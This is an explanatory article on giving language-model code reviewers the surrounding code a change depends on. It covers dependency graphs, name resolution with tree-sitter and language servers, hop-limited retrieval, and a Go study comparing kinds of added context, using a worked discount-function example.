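# Supplying language-model code reviewers with the code that a change depends on

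## Why a changed line cannot be judged from the diff alone

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to software before it is merged, looking for faults and commenting on naming, structure and style. Language models now do part of this work by reading the text of the change and writing similar comments. The quality of those comments depends partly on what else the model gets to read, because a change can look correct on its own lines and still break code in another file.

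Programmers keep a project's files in a repository. To change them, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before anyone merges it into the repository. Reviewers usually see a pull request as a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, each marked with a plus or minus sign. A diff is divided into hunks, which are continuous blocks of changed lines with a few unchanged lines on either side to help the reader find the place. A reviewer model is any language model whose task is to find faults in a code change, whatever software surrounds the model.

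A unit is a single function, method, class or file. When one function calls another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. A type definition declares what kind of value a name stands for. Data flow is the path a value takes through a program, from the code that produces it, through assignments, arguments and return values, to the code that uses it. Cross-unit context is any code outside the changed unit that affects whether the change is correct.

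### A change that looks like a tidy-up

Suppose a shop's software has a function that looks up a customer's discount, and a pull request contains this hunk:

```diff
 def discount(user) -> Rate:
-    return load_rate(user) / 100
+    return load_rate(user)
```

The new line is shorter, the syntax is valid, and the function still returns a rate. Most readers would take it for a tidy-up. The rest of the repository contains these lines:

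```python
# rates.py
def load_rate(user):
    return db.get(user).percent    # 15 for 15 percent

# money.py
Rate = float    # a fraction from 0 to 1

# checkout.py
total = price * (1 - discount(user))
charge(total)
```

Suppose a customer with a 15 percent discount buys an item priced at 100. Before the change, discount(user) returns 15 / 100 = 0.15, and the customer pays 100 × (1 − 0.15) = 85. After the change, discount(user) returns 15, and the total is 100 × (1 − 15) = −1400.

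Even a skilled reviewer cannot tell from the hunk alone whether this change introduces a bug or fixes one. The division by 100 suggests that load_rate returns a percentage, but in a second repository it could return 0.15. There the old code would produce 0.0015 and charge the customer 99.85, and the same diff would fix the error. A reviewer who sees only the hunk can guess, or can ask the author whether load_rate returns a percentage, which is reasonable once but would become a nuisance if repeated on every pull request.

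Each piece of code connected to the changed line gives the reviewer different information. The callee, load_rate, returns 15, which could be intentional, since the team may have decided to pass percentages from now on. But 15 is outside the range permitted by the type definition. An automatic type checker would still pass the change, because Rate is only another name for float and the range is given in a comment. That comment may be out of date, but the caller subtracts the value from 1, which makes sense only for a fraction, so the change breaks the calculation there. The data flow shows that the error is serious, because the wrong number passes from discount through total into charge() and affects a customer's bill. The reviewer would need one more lookup to find out whether charge() rejects a negative amount or pays the customer 1,400.

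The same problem occurs in real changes. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, describe a case adapted from a Google repository, where a new test helper for deleting builds called an interface named EventsV1alpha1. The human reviewer asked whether it should be V1beta1. A language model given only the hunk suggested checking that the build exists before deleting it, advice that could apply to any deletion. When the prompt also included the matching helper for creating builds, from another file in the same change, the model listed the outdated version among its suggestions. Many faults can be found without such extra code. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) marked only 233 of 1,505 review comments as requiring repository-wide context.

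### Early reviewer models read one hunk at a time

The first models trained for code review had no access to any of this related code. The best known is CodeReviewer, introduced in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) and trained on GitHub pull requests in nine programming languages. It had 223 million parameters, which is small by present standards, and took a single diff hunk as input. Li and colleagues considered a whole file or function "too large to process", because review comments and revisions may be scattered throughout it. They also held that reviewers should not comment on unchanged code. That is a reasonable rule for where to comment, but unchanged code can still be the reason a changed line is wrong.

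CodeReviewer performed three tasks: predicting whether a hunk needs a comment, writing the comment, and revising the code to satisfy it. Its predictions were scored with three measures used throughout the field. Precision is the share of reported issues that are real, recall is the share of real issues that are reported, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either of them is low. CodeReviewer reached a precision of 78.6 percent and a recall of 65.6 percent, for an F1 of 71.5. These scores rest on a weak definition of "real", because Li and colleagues counted a hunk as having an issue if a human had commented on it, whether the comment concerned a crash or a method that should be private.

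Reviewer models did much worse on faults that had caused damage. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected C++ changes that had caused recorded losses at a video company and ran several reviewer models on them. CodeReviewer found none of the key bugs. Lu and colleagues' own system, which supplied code from around the hunk, found 42 percent in its best configuration. They partly blame hunk-sized input, which leaves out the declarations, definitions and assignments that a reviewer would need. But their system also ran on models with at least 70 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from context.

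Sun and colleagues' experiment separates the causes better. They took 1,438 Go hunks from CodeReviewer's own benchmark and counted how often at least one generated comment led to exactly the code revision that the humans had made. CodeReviewer's comments did so for 15.02 percent of the hunks. A general language model reading the same hunks reached 17.15 percent when it named one issue per hunk and 21.83 percent when it listed every issue it could find. Adding the enclosing function and similar code from the same change raised that to 25.59 percent. Pooling the comments written with and without this context gave 28.00 percent, but produced about seven comments per hunk. The 3.76-point gain from added code is modest but not trivial, given that the human reviewers' own comments reached 36.09 percent.

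### Why not paste in the whole repository

If judging a change requires the surrounding code, the obvious remedy is to give the reviewer model the whole codebase. The codebase must then fit within the model's input limit, which is measured in tokens, fragments of a few characters each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a large 2026 model, gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, or some 90,000 lines of code at roughly ten tokens per line. Many projects fit, but the C++ codebases that Lu and colleagues worked on run to hundreds of thousands of lines and would not.

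Cost is the next obstacle. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for this model and doubles the rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A 900,000-token prompt costs $18 in input alone, against 20 cents for a 20,000-token prompt, and a pull request often goes through several rounds of review. Text that the provider still has cached from an earlier request costs a tenth as much to reread. Some providers also don't charge extra for long prompts. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announces one rate for the full window, which brings the cost of 900,000 tokens on Opus 4.6 to $4.50. Even that adds up for a company that merges hundreds of changes a day, though a team responsible for a payment system might gladly pay it.

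Another objection to supplying more code is that the extra text may make the review worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of extra text by taking short problems that models could already solve and inserting irrelevant text between the facts and the question. The models also had to recite the facts, to check that they had not simply lost them. With inputs stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space. The size of the drop varied considerably by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost only 3.1 points from a score of 68.3 on a coding test.

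Padding with blank space is very different from padding with code, some of which will be useful. *RepoReasoner* (2026) compares 10,000 with 30,000 tokens of retrieved repository code on a task where models predict a program's output. The larger amount raised one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 36.0 to 40.3 percent and lowered its code-specialised counterpart's from 40.4 to 37.8 percent. In code review, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that all eight models tested did worse as their input grew from the diff to fuller context.

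Some of this may no longer apply to newer models. The programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on OpenAI's own eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent at up to a million. Needle tests check whether a model can find items planted in a long text. Du and colleagues argued that a model can find the facts and still fail to use them, so a high needle score doesn't resolve their concern. It does weaken the older complaint that models can't find the evidence in long prompts.

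### The four choices

A person or program therefore has to select which context to include. Engineers set a token budget that limits the amount of text in the prompt or one part of it. Every system that fills such a budget with cross-unit context makes four choices.

One difficulty is finding the dependencies. A text search for "discount" would find the line in checkout.py, but also every comment, test and unrelated variable that contains the word, and it would miss any code that calls the function by another name. Software that parses the code can follow definitions and calls much more exactly, but how well it does so depends on the language. Sun and colleagues chose Go partly because a program can resolve names more reliably in Go than in Python.

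The retrieved code must also be ranked, because it may not all fit in the prompt. The discount function might have forty callers, of which thirty-nine display the rate on a screen and one computes a bill. If the prompt has room for only five, a bad ranking leaves out the billing caller, the only one that shows the full effect of the change.

How the added code is presented can decide the outcome of a review. To save space, a system may include only a callee's signature, the line with its name, arguments and return type. Lu and colleagues collect callees in this form in the most extensive setting they tried. A signature is enough for many changes, but the signature of load_rate does not contain the 15, so the reviewer model has to guess again. Order and labelling also matter, because the model has to be able to tell the changed code from the code included for reference.

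The last choice is whether a fixed program or the reviewer model selects the code to fetch. In some systems, a program called a context builder applies the same rules to every change and arranges the selected code in the prompt before the reviewer model reads anything. In others, the reviewer model fetches code itself with search and file-reading tools. A context builder will fetch load_rate every time, even though many reviews don't need it. A model with tools can fetch code only for lines that look odd, but it may then miss the problem with the discount change, which looks like a tidy-up.

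## How a repository is turned into a graph of dependencies

To find the callers, callees and types connected to a changed line, a context builder needs a record of which code uses which. Many systems keep this record as a code graph, whose nodes are pieces of code and whose edges are relations between them, such as one function calling another. These systems build the graph by parsing the files, listing the names they define, matching each use of a name to its definition, and adding the edges. Matching names is the hard part, and tools differ mostly in how thoroughly they do it.

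### From text to edges

A parser turns a source file into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code nest inside one another. Suppose the discount function from the earlier example is in a file called discounts.py. The top of its tree is a function definition, with a parameter named user and a return type named Rate. Below that is a return statement containing a call to something named load_rate. The tree contains only that name, so it doesn't show which load_rate the code means or whether one exists. Many tools parse files with tree-sitter, an open-source parser with grammars for more than 100 languages. Tree-sitter can still produce a tree when a file contains a syntax error.

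The tool then goes through every tree and lists the symbols, which are the functions, classes, types and other names that the code defines. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that files each definition under two keys, a short name (such as load_rate) and a qualified name that includes the module (such as rates.load_rate).

The tool then uses that list to try to resolve each call. Codebase-Memory has six rules, each with a confidence score. If discounts.py imports load_rate from rates.py, the match scores 0.95. An import path that matches only in part scores 0.85, and a definition in the same module as the call scores 0.90. If those rules fail and exactly one function in the project has the right name, that match scores 0.75, or less if the calling file doesn't import it. When several functions share the name, the tool picks the one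 in the nearest module, with a score of 0.55. As a last resort, it accepts a similar name, which scores 0.30 to 0.40. Vogel and colleagues estimate that the import and same-module rules resolve about 80 percent of calls in well-structured code. The scores let a context builder prefer more reliable edges, but each score is a fixed value for its rule, not a measured error rate.

Once the names have definitions, the tool can add edges. Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a survey of systems that retrieve code for language models, distinguish six kinds. Applied to the discount example, they give this graph:

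| Edge | What it connects | In the discount example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A file or class to the code inside it | discounts.py to discount; rates.py to load_rate; money.py to Rate |
| Import | A file to another file whose names it uses | discounts.py to rates.py and money.py; checkout.py to discounts.py |
| Inheritance | A class to the class it extends | None |
| Call | A piece of code to a function it invokes | discount to load_rate; checkout.py to discount and to charge |
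| Data flow | The place that produces a value to the place that uses it | load_rate's result to discount's result, then to total, then to charge |
| Control flow | A condition or loop to the code it governs | None, because the charge always runs |

Some tools add other kinds of edges. Codebase-Memory has an edge from a function to each type it uses, which would connect discount directly to Rate. It also has edges from tests to the code they test, and from a web request in one service to the function that handles it in another.

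The graph has edges from discount to load_rate and Rate, and from checkout.py to discount and charge. Almost everything the reviewer needed is therefore one step from discount, the changed function, and charge is two steps away. If checkout.py checked that the total was positive before calling charge, a control-flow edge would connect that check to the call, and the reviewer would learn that the shop never processes a total of −1400.

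Codebase-Memory deliberately stores relationships in the graph and leaves the source lines in their files. The context builder therefore has to follow the edge to load_rate and then fetch the text that contains the 15, which is the decisive evidence.

### Matching names, asking a compiler, or analysing the whole program

Parsing the code's syntax and matching names is the least compute-intensive way to find the graph's edges. On a laptop, Codebase-Memory indexed Django, a large Python web framework, in about 6 seconds, producing a graph with 49,000 nodes and 196,000 edges. The Linux kernel, with 28 million lines of code, took about 3 minutes.

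Matching calls to definitions by name goes wrong when a name is common. For example, load_rate calls db.get(user), and a project may define dozens of methods named get. The import statements don't show which one is called, because that depends on the object db holds. A tool that uses only names has to pick the nearest candidate or leave the call unresolved.

Static typing makes it much easier to find the method that a call such as db.get() refers to. In a statically typed language such as Java or Go, each variable has a type that the compiler can work out before the program runs. If db has the type CustomerStore, the tool looks for get in CustomerStore and ignores every other get. Python doesn't require type declarations, so a tool must infer the type from the assignments that reach db, and sometimes it can't. A declared type may still leave several possibilities, because an interface can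 have many implementations, but the tool then has a short list to consider instead of every get in the project. Codebase-Memory makes an extra pass over Go, C and C++ code to track the type of each variable and use it to find the right method.

To test how much the shortcuts reduce accuracy, Vogel and colleagues gave the same questions about code structure to two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. One agent queried the graph, and the other searched and read files. Across 31 repositories, each in a different language, the graph agent scored 0.83 using about 1,000 tokens per question, and the file-reading agent scored 0.92 using about 10,000. The graph agent did as well or better at finding heavily used functions and ranking callers in 19 languages. The file-reading agent did better in 10 languages at finding every place that calls a function, which reviewers often need to do. The graph agent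 did worst on C code full of macros, scoring 0.58 against 1.00, because tree-sitter's trees don't represent what the macros expand to. The first author graded the answers, and each language had only one repository, so the differences between languages are only a rough guide.

A language server, which code editors query to find where a symbol is defined or used, resolves names more exactly. It applies the language's own rules about scope, imports and types, much as a compiler does. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call to each of five functions in a Python library. The model's precision was 0.76 with plain text search and 1.00 with the language server. Recall was about two thirds either way, because the model stopped looking too soon. The language server used 19 percent more tokens, mostly because it returned only file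 names and line numbers, so the model had to open the files.

The precision was perfect partly because Xu took the correct answers from pyright, the same language server that the model was using. The results for individual functions are more informative. In a TypeScript web framework, text search had a precision of 0.07 for a function named parseAccept, and the language server greatly improved the results. For another function, decodeBase64, text search already had a precision of 1.00, and the language server made no difference.

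Language servers also need to be warmed up before they are queried. When Xu queried pyright for the uses of one function immediately after starting it, it returned one reference, the definition itself. Waiting 40 seconds did not change the result. After Xu's software had opened every source file, pyright returned 14 references. The warm-up took about 15 seconds in a repository of only 19 files. A different Python server found 5 of 15 references to the same function. A context builder that queries a server too early, or uses a weak one, gets an incomplete list with no error message, and the reviewer model may conclude that a function has no other callers.

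If a repository is indexed during the build, the review doesn't have to wait for the analysis. Serena, an open-source toolkit that connects coding agents to language servers, can analyse a project in advance and save its symbols to disk. The saved index has to match the commit under review.

Full program analysis adds the edges that name resolution alone can't supply. Its best-known form is the code property graph, which security researchers introduced in 2014 to search for vulnerabilities. It joins three structures into one:

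- the syntax tree;
- a control-flow graph, which shows the orders in which statements can run;
- a program dependence graph, which shows which statements supply values to which others and which conditions decide whether a statement runs.

An analyst can search the combined graph for every path on which the result of load_rate reaches charge without passing a check that it lies between 0 and 1. Joern is an open-source tool that builds such graphs. CodeQL, which GitHub owns, stores facts about code in a relational database and provides a language for querying them.

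Tao and colleagues consider graphs with data-flow and control-flow edges the most precise way to describe a program's behaviour without running it, but they found such edges in only a few of the 33 systems they compared. The analysis depends on the programming language, becomes complicated when values cross function boundaries, and takes a lot of computation. Vogel and colleagues add that Joern-style graphs and CodeQL require special databases and query languages that were not designed for language models.

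Data-flow edges would probably not be worth computing for the discount change, because a call edge leads to `checkout.py`, and once the reviewer model has those two lines it can easily follow `total` into `charge`. They become more valuable when a value passes through six functions in five files before it causes a problem. None of these methods reliably finds a call whose target the program chooses only at run time. Such a call can result in a missing edge, which is a real dependency that the graph lacks.

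### Lines, functions or files

The builder also has to decide how much code each node represents. Most systems in Tao and colleagues' survey use files, classes and functions. *ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026), for example, built a graph of directories, files, classes and functions and gave coding agents tools for finding callers in it. The agents had to rewrite the missing contents of a Python file, and those with the tools did better than those without on every model tested. But among agents without the tools, viewing more of the callers was associated with better results only on tasks of above-average difficulty, and not on the very hardest.

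A node can be as small as a single line of code, as in *RepoGraph* (Ouyang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024. *RepoGraph* labelled a line as a definition if it introduced a function or class and as a reference if it used one. It discarded calls to Python's built-in functions and to outside libraries, since a programmer learns little about the project from a call to `len`. The graphs still averaged 1,419 nodes and 26,392 edges.

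A line-level graph points to the exact line in checkout.py where the subtraction happens, which saves tokens if the file is long. But a single line can be hard to interpret, and RepoGraph's edges covered only containment and calls, so they would not trace the wrong value through total. A file-level graph shows that checkout.py depends on discounts.py, but the reviewer may then have to read 800 lines to find the one that matters. Functions are a reasonable default because they are usually short enough to put in a prompt and complete enough to understand.

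### How far to follow the edges

Once the graph exists, the context builder can collect the nodes near the changed function, usually with a depth-limited breadth-first search. The search starts at the changed function's node and collects every node one edge away. From each of those, it collects the nodes one edge further out, skipping any it already has, and it stops after a set number of steps, or hops.

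The number of nodes grows quickly. If every node leads to 8 others that the search has not yet reached, the totals, leaving out the starting node, are:

- one hop: 8
- two hops: 8 + 8² = 72
- three hops: 8 + 8² + 8³ = 584

At 150 tokens per function, two hops would collect 10,800 tokens of code and three hops would collect 87,600. Overlap reduces these totals, because many paths in real code lead back to the same functions. The totals can also be much higher, since a logging function may have a thousand callers, and a search that passes through it will collect code from all over the repository. Context builders therefore often restrict which kinds of edge the search may follow, and in which direction.

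Ouyang and colleagues measured this growth. The context within one hop of a search term averaged 11.6 nodes and 2,311 tokens, and the context within two hops averaged 54.5 nodes and 10,505 tokens. They added this context to Agentless, a system that used GPT-4o to try to fix 300 real GitHub issues. Agentless fixed 27.33 percent of the issues without the graph, 29.67 percent with one hop and 26.00 percent with two. When a language model first summarised the two-hop context in about 1,200 tokens, the rate rose to 28.67 percent. The best and worst results are only 11 issues apart, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the ranking could easily change. But the drop at two hops fits the evidence that extra text can worsen results even when the right code is in the prompt.

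### Keeping the graph up to date

A code graph describes one version of the repository, so any commit can make it outdated. Rebuilding the whole graph after every commit is simple but wasteful, because most commits change only a few files. Codebase-Memory instead stores a hash of each file, which is a short value computed from the file's contents. When a file's hash changes, the tool deletes that file's nodes and edges and parses the file again. An update takes about 1.2 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for a full build of the Django graph.

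A commit can make the graph wrong even for files it didn't change. Suppose a commit renames discount to discount_rate and the author forgets to update checkout.py. The file's text is unchanged, but its call edge now points to a function that no longer exists. Or a commit might add a second function named load_rate elsewhere in the project, so that a match that relied on the name being unique is no longer safe. To keep the graph correct, an updater has to resolve names again in both the changed file and the files that depend on it.

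Another way to limit the work is to build only the part of the graph that a task requires. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, tried this for code generation, where a model writes the body of a Python function from its signature and description. A language model looks at the repository's folder structure, picks files that seem relevant, and chooses some of their functions as starting points. It then repeats a short cycle up to ten times:

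1. Select one function from the list of candidates.
2. Read its source code.
3. Name the functions that it calls, using the import statements in its file as a guide, and add them to the candidates.

The system searches the repository for each function the model names and drops any that it can't find, which removes invented functions and calls to standard libraries. At the end, the model keeps the five most useful functions it has read, and the system throws the graph away.

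Liu and colleagues combined this method with a search for similar functions and tested it on 230 tasks using Qwen3-Coder-30B. It took 148 seconds, against 1,096 seconds for RepoScope, an earlier system that builds a graph of the whole repository. The generated code passed its tests on 49.48 percent of tasks, against 42.96 percent for RepoScope. The combined method used more tokens per function, 13,090 against 5,110, and cost $0.0039 per function against $0.0020. When it used only the starting points, without the repeated cycle, the pass rate was 46.52 percent and the token count fell by almost half.

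The 7.4-fold speed advantage depends on what the partial graph is compared with. RepoScope spent 875 of its 1,096 seconds preparing its index, and a team that kept its graph from one commit to the next would do most of that work only once. RepoScope also runs a Python type analyser, which is far slower than the name matching that indexed Django in 6 seconds. The case for a partial graph is therefore strongest when a team wants careful resolution in a repository that changes constantly.

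A more serious limitation for code review is that Liu and colleagues did not ask the model to find a function's callers, which can be anywhere in the repository. In a manual check of 60 expansion steps, the model identified all of a function's callees 93.22 percent of the time. It could do so because callees appear in the function's own text. A reviewer would already have the changed function, discount, as a starting point, but the method would lead from there to load_rate and not to checkout.py, where the damage occurs.

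### A tool built for review

The open-source tool code-review-graph applies several of these techniques to code review. It parses a repository with tree-sitter and saves the graph in a local database, with nodes for functions, classes and imports and edges for calls, inheritance and test coverage. Each time a programmer saves a file or makes a commit, the tool uses hashes to find what changed and parses only that. Its developers say updating a project of 2,900 files takes less than 2 seconds. When a file changes, the tool follows the edges to the callers, dependents and tests that the change might affect, which the project calls the blast radius. It then gives an AI assistant a compact summary of them so the assistant can choose what to read.

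The project's own benchmark, published with version 2.3.2, covers 13 commits in six repositories. It compares the size of this summary with the size of the source files that an assistant would otherwise read in full. The summary was smaller by a factor of 8.2 on average. The largest reduction was 16.4-fold, on gin, a Go web framework. The worst result was on express, a small JavaScript framework, where the source files averaged 693 tokens and the summary 983. The developers explain that for a small change to a single file, the description of the graph can be longer than the file.

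Reading whole files is a weak baseline, because a reviewer model that searched for `discount` and read ten lines around each result would also use far fewer tokens. The summaries are also too short to contain much code. On fastapi, a Python framework, they averaged 614 tokens, enough for perhaps four short functions, so the assistant will often have to open files afterwards and use some of the tokens it saved.

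The benchmark also tested whether the tool could predict which files a change affects. Recall was 1.0 and precision was 0.38, so roughly six in ten flagged files were false alarms. That balance is sensible for review, because an unnecessary file uses some tokens but a missed one can hide a bug. However, the test covered only 13 commits, and the project's page doesn't explain how its developers decided which files were affected. If they relied on the same graph, an edge missing from it would be missing from both the prediction and the answer key.

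The benchmark's heading includes the phrase "higher review quality", but none of its tables shows the number of faults found or false reports made. Token savings can't measure review quality, because a tool that supplied no context would save even more tokens.

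## Looking up definitions, callers and callees of the changed code

A context builder that queries a language server must choose which names to look up. Even a short hunk can mention a dozen names, most of which don't affect whether the change is correct. Sun and colleagues, whose Go experiment gave a first measure of how much context helps, tried two methods: looking up every name on the changed lines, and looking up only the names that a particular kind of edit puts at risk. They compared the looked-up code with three alternatives that could fill the same space: the rest of the changed function, similar code from the same commit, and code picked at random.

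### Asking about every name on the changed lines

This method has five steps:

1. Tree-sitter lists every name on the changed lines, as they stand in the new version of the file.
2. For each name, the context builder asks gopls, the Go language server, for its definition, the definition of its type, and every place that uses it.
3. Gopls answers with single lines, so the builder expands each one into a block. For a function or type, the block is the whole definition. For a variable's definition, or a use of any name, it is the line plus up to three non-blank lines on either side.
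4. The builder removes duplicates. It merges overlapping blocks, drops definitions that lie inside a larger one, and skips code that the prompt already contains.
5. It arranges the blocks in the order in which the names appear in the hunk, with each name's definition first, then its type, then its uses. It sorts the uses by how closely each file's path resembles the path of the reviewed file, and keeps at most five blocks of them per name.

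The builder prints the file, the line numbers and the query that found the code above each block, so the reviewer model can tell a definition from a use. If a block overlaps another changed part of the code, the builder prints that part as a diff.

The type lookup helps when a definition alone gives too little information. If a changed line uses a variable named cfg, its definition may be only "var cfg Config", and the reviewer model needs the definition of Config to learn what cfg holds. According to Go's documentation for gopls, the lookup also works on functions, returning the type of a function's result if the function has exactly one result type with a name, not counting errors.

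Suppose the shop's code from the discount example were written in Go, and load_rate declared that it returns a Rate. The new line, "return load_rate(user)", contains two names to look up, load_rate and user. The definition of load_rate shows the 15, and the type lookup adds the range that Rate allows, so the reviewer model would have good reason to flag the line. Looking up user would be less useful, because it might add a long type definition with fields for addresses and passwords.

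But the builder doesn't look up discount itself, because that name is on the function's first line, which the change didn't touch. It looks up the other callers of load_rate, which the changed line mentions, but not the callers of discount, so checkout.py is left out of the prompt. The same thing happens with most changes inside a function's body.

Gopls can already find the callers of changed code. Its call hierarchy query takes any position in a file and lists the calls to the function around it, except those whose target the program chooses at run time. A context builder that ran this kind of query on every hunk would find checkout.py, but it would also add text to almost every review, since most edits fall inside a function.

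The limit of five blocks could still exclude the important caller, because sorting by file path is a poor way to rank risk. For example, discounts_ui.py only displays the rate but is three character edits away from discounts.py, while checkout.py is six away.

The builder also handles deleted code poorly. It takes names only from the new version of the file, so if a hunk just removes a call to a validation function, the builder has no name to look up. The reviewer model gets the deleted line without the function's definition and has to guess what the function checked.

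### Rules keyed to the kind of edit

The alternative is to compare the old and new versions of the file, work out what kind of edit the author made, and look up only what that edit could affect. Sun and colleagues wrote 13 rules for this, which fit into 11 rows:

| What the hunk does | What the context builder fetches |
|---|---|
| Adds an import | Uses of the imported package |
| Mentions a type for the first time | The type's definition |
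| Defines a new type | Uses of the type |
| Changes what a type inherits or implements | The related type's definition, and uses of the type itself |
| Renames or deletes a type | Text matches for the old name |
| Adds a call, or changes a call's arguments | The called function's definition |
| Defines a function, or changes its signature | Uses of the function |
| Mentions a variable for the first time | The variable's definition |
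| Declares a new variable | Uses of the variable |
| Changes a variable's value | The variable's definition and uses |
| Assigns a string to a variable | Text matches for the string |

When a function's signature changes, the builder fetches its callers because the change can break every one of them, and when the change adds a call, the builder fetches the callee because the programmer may have misunderstood it.

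None of the rules applies to the discount change. The hunk removes a division from a return statement, but it adds no call or declaration and leaves the existing call's arguments and the function's signature unchanged. The reviewer model would therefore get no looked-up code, not even load_rate. If the change had also added a region parameter to discount, the signature rule would have fetched the function's uses, including the subtraction in checkout.py. The rules therefore miss callers when a change affects a function's behaviour but not its interface. Such changes are often more dangerous than interface changes because they cause no compiler errors.

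A real change to the Go library of OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, shows a similar gap. The author added a check that a link was valid before a call to the function addLink. The human reviewer suggested moving the check into addLink so that every caller would benefit. The reviewer model could make the same suggestion when its prompt included the body of addLink, but tended to miss it otherwise. The every-name method fetches that body, but the rules would look up only SpanContext and IsValid, the names the new check introduced, because the call to addLink was not new.

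### What counted as a successful review

Sun and colleagues began with 2,889 Go review comments from CodeReviewer's code-revision test set. They recovered the repositories for 2,786 of them and kept the 1,438 whose hunks had at most 20 lines. The hunks come from 54 open-source repositories. The reviewer model was DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from late 2024, run at the setting that minimises randomness. Its answers still varied, so they ran every configuration three times and averaged the results. Some of the counts below therefore have decimals.

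To score the comments, they used a version of CodeReviewer trained to revise code. The model rewrote the original lines based on one generated comment at a time. A hunk counted as solved if the model produced the human author's exact revision from any comment in the hunk's list.

This avoids comparing the wording of comments, which can differ completely even when they describe the same fault. It is still an indirect measure of review quality, because a correct comment fails if CodeReviewer can't carry it out, and that happens often. In the original tests by Li and colleagues, across nine languages, CodeReviewer reproduced the human revision only 30.32 percent of the time, even when given the human reviewer's own comment. A comment also fails if it describes a different but equally real fault. In the shop example, a reviewer model could correctly explain that discount now returns 15 where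 checkout.py needs 0.15. But if the author had fixed the problem in checkout.py, the comment would probably not lead to a matching revision.

Li and colleagues assumed that when an author revised lines after a comment, the comment had helped to cause the revision, which won't always be true. Every hunk in the data set drew both a comment and a revision, so there are no clean hunks on which a reviewer model could raise a false alarm. The measure is also closer to recall than to precision, because a list with one useful comment and six useless ones scores as well as the useful comment alone.

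It also favours longer lists, because each extra comment is another chance to match. This affects comparisons between contexts, because the reviewer model wrote more when it had more to read, averaging 4.1 comments per hunk with the best context and 3.1 with none. Sun and colleagues also report results for lists cut to a fixed length, which allow a rough correction. The first three comments from a pooled list, most of them written with the best context, solved 24.29 percent of hunks. The no-context list, at nearly the same average length, solved 21.83 percent. The difference of 2.46 points is about two thirds of the 3.76 points gained from the best context when list length was not limited. When the model was prompted for only the most important issue, the same context added 1.16 points.

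### What each kind of context added

The enclosing function is the full body of the function that contains the change, or a window of up to 50 lines if there is no such function. To find similar code, the context builder cut the files changed in the same commit into blocks of about 20 lines. It scored each block by how closely its lines matched the wording of the added lines, and kept the best five. The random control used eight 20-line blocks from those files, which made it about as long as the best combination.

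| Context in the prompt | Lines added | Comments per hunk | Hunks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.83% |
| Random blocks | 149 | 3.9 | 23.04% |
| Enclosing function | 67 | 3.7 | 23.62% |
| Definitions and uses | 81 | 3.7 | 23.71% |
| Similar code | 83 | 3.9 | 23.99% |
| Definitions and uses, similar code | 163 | 4.0 | 24.18% |
| Enclosing function, definitions and uses | 135 | 3.9 | 24.90% |
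| Enclosing function, similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.59% |
| All three | 216 | 4.3 | 24.87% |

Looking up every name gained 1.88 points over no context, or 27 more hunks out of 1,438. This small gain was statistically significant in two of the three runs. Supplying the enclosing function did about as well with less text, and supplying similar code did slightly better. The three methods differ by only about five hunks, too few to rank them with confidence.

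Definitions alone, including type definitions, gained 1.09 points with 27 lines of code, and uses alone gained 1.35 points with 57 lines, so definitions are the better choice when space is short. The 13 rules also used 27 lines but gained 1.74 points, solving 23.57 percent of hunks. That is almost the full gain from looking up every name, with a third of the text. Sun and colleagues still prefer looking up every name, citing its slightly higher score and the addLink case. The scores differ by two hunks, so a team that pays for its tokens could reasonably choose the rules.

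The result for random blocks casts the most doubt on the value of careful lookup. Adding them gained 1.21 points, which is nearly two thirds of the gain from looking up every name and slightly more than the gain from definitions alone. Sun and colleagues note that all their main retrieval methods did better than random blocks, and conclude that the choice of context matters as well as the amount. They are probably right, especially since looking up every name used little more than half as many lines. But it solved only about ten more hunks than the random blocks, and Sun and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison.

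The random blocks came from files changed in the same commit, so they were already much more relevant than random code from the whole repository. They might show the project's naming habits, a related function, or another part of the same feature. Some of the gain may also come from the number of comments, since the reviewer model wrote 3.9 per hunk with random blocks and 3.7 with looked-up code.

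Sun and colleagues also had the reviewer model read the bare hunks twice and pooled the comments. The two runs together solved 353 hunks, while a single run with definitions and uses solved 341. A second attempt without context therefore helped more than the lookup, although it produced a longer list of comments for someone to read.

The instructions in the prompt also mattered. The main experiment used a detailed prompt with a checklist of defect types and a procedure. Sun and colleagues repeated it with a short prompt that only asked for all potential issues. Without context, the short prompt solved 22.41 percent of hunks, slightly more than the detailed one. Adding definitions and uses left the result almost unchanged at 22.34 percent, and adding similar code lowered it to 22.14 percent. Adding the enclosing function still raised it to 23.90 percent, and all three kinds of context together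 raised it to 24.69 percent.

Sun and colleagues suggest that, without detailed guidance, a model has to understand the local code before it can use code further away. Adding definitions and uses also lengthened the lists in this experiment, from 2.6 comments to 2.9, but the score did not improve, so a longer list does not guarantee a higher score. The safest reading is that a context builder should add the enclosing function first, since it helped under both prompts. Looked-up code is less certain to help, and its value has to be checked with the prompt that the reviewer model will use.

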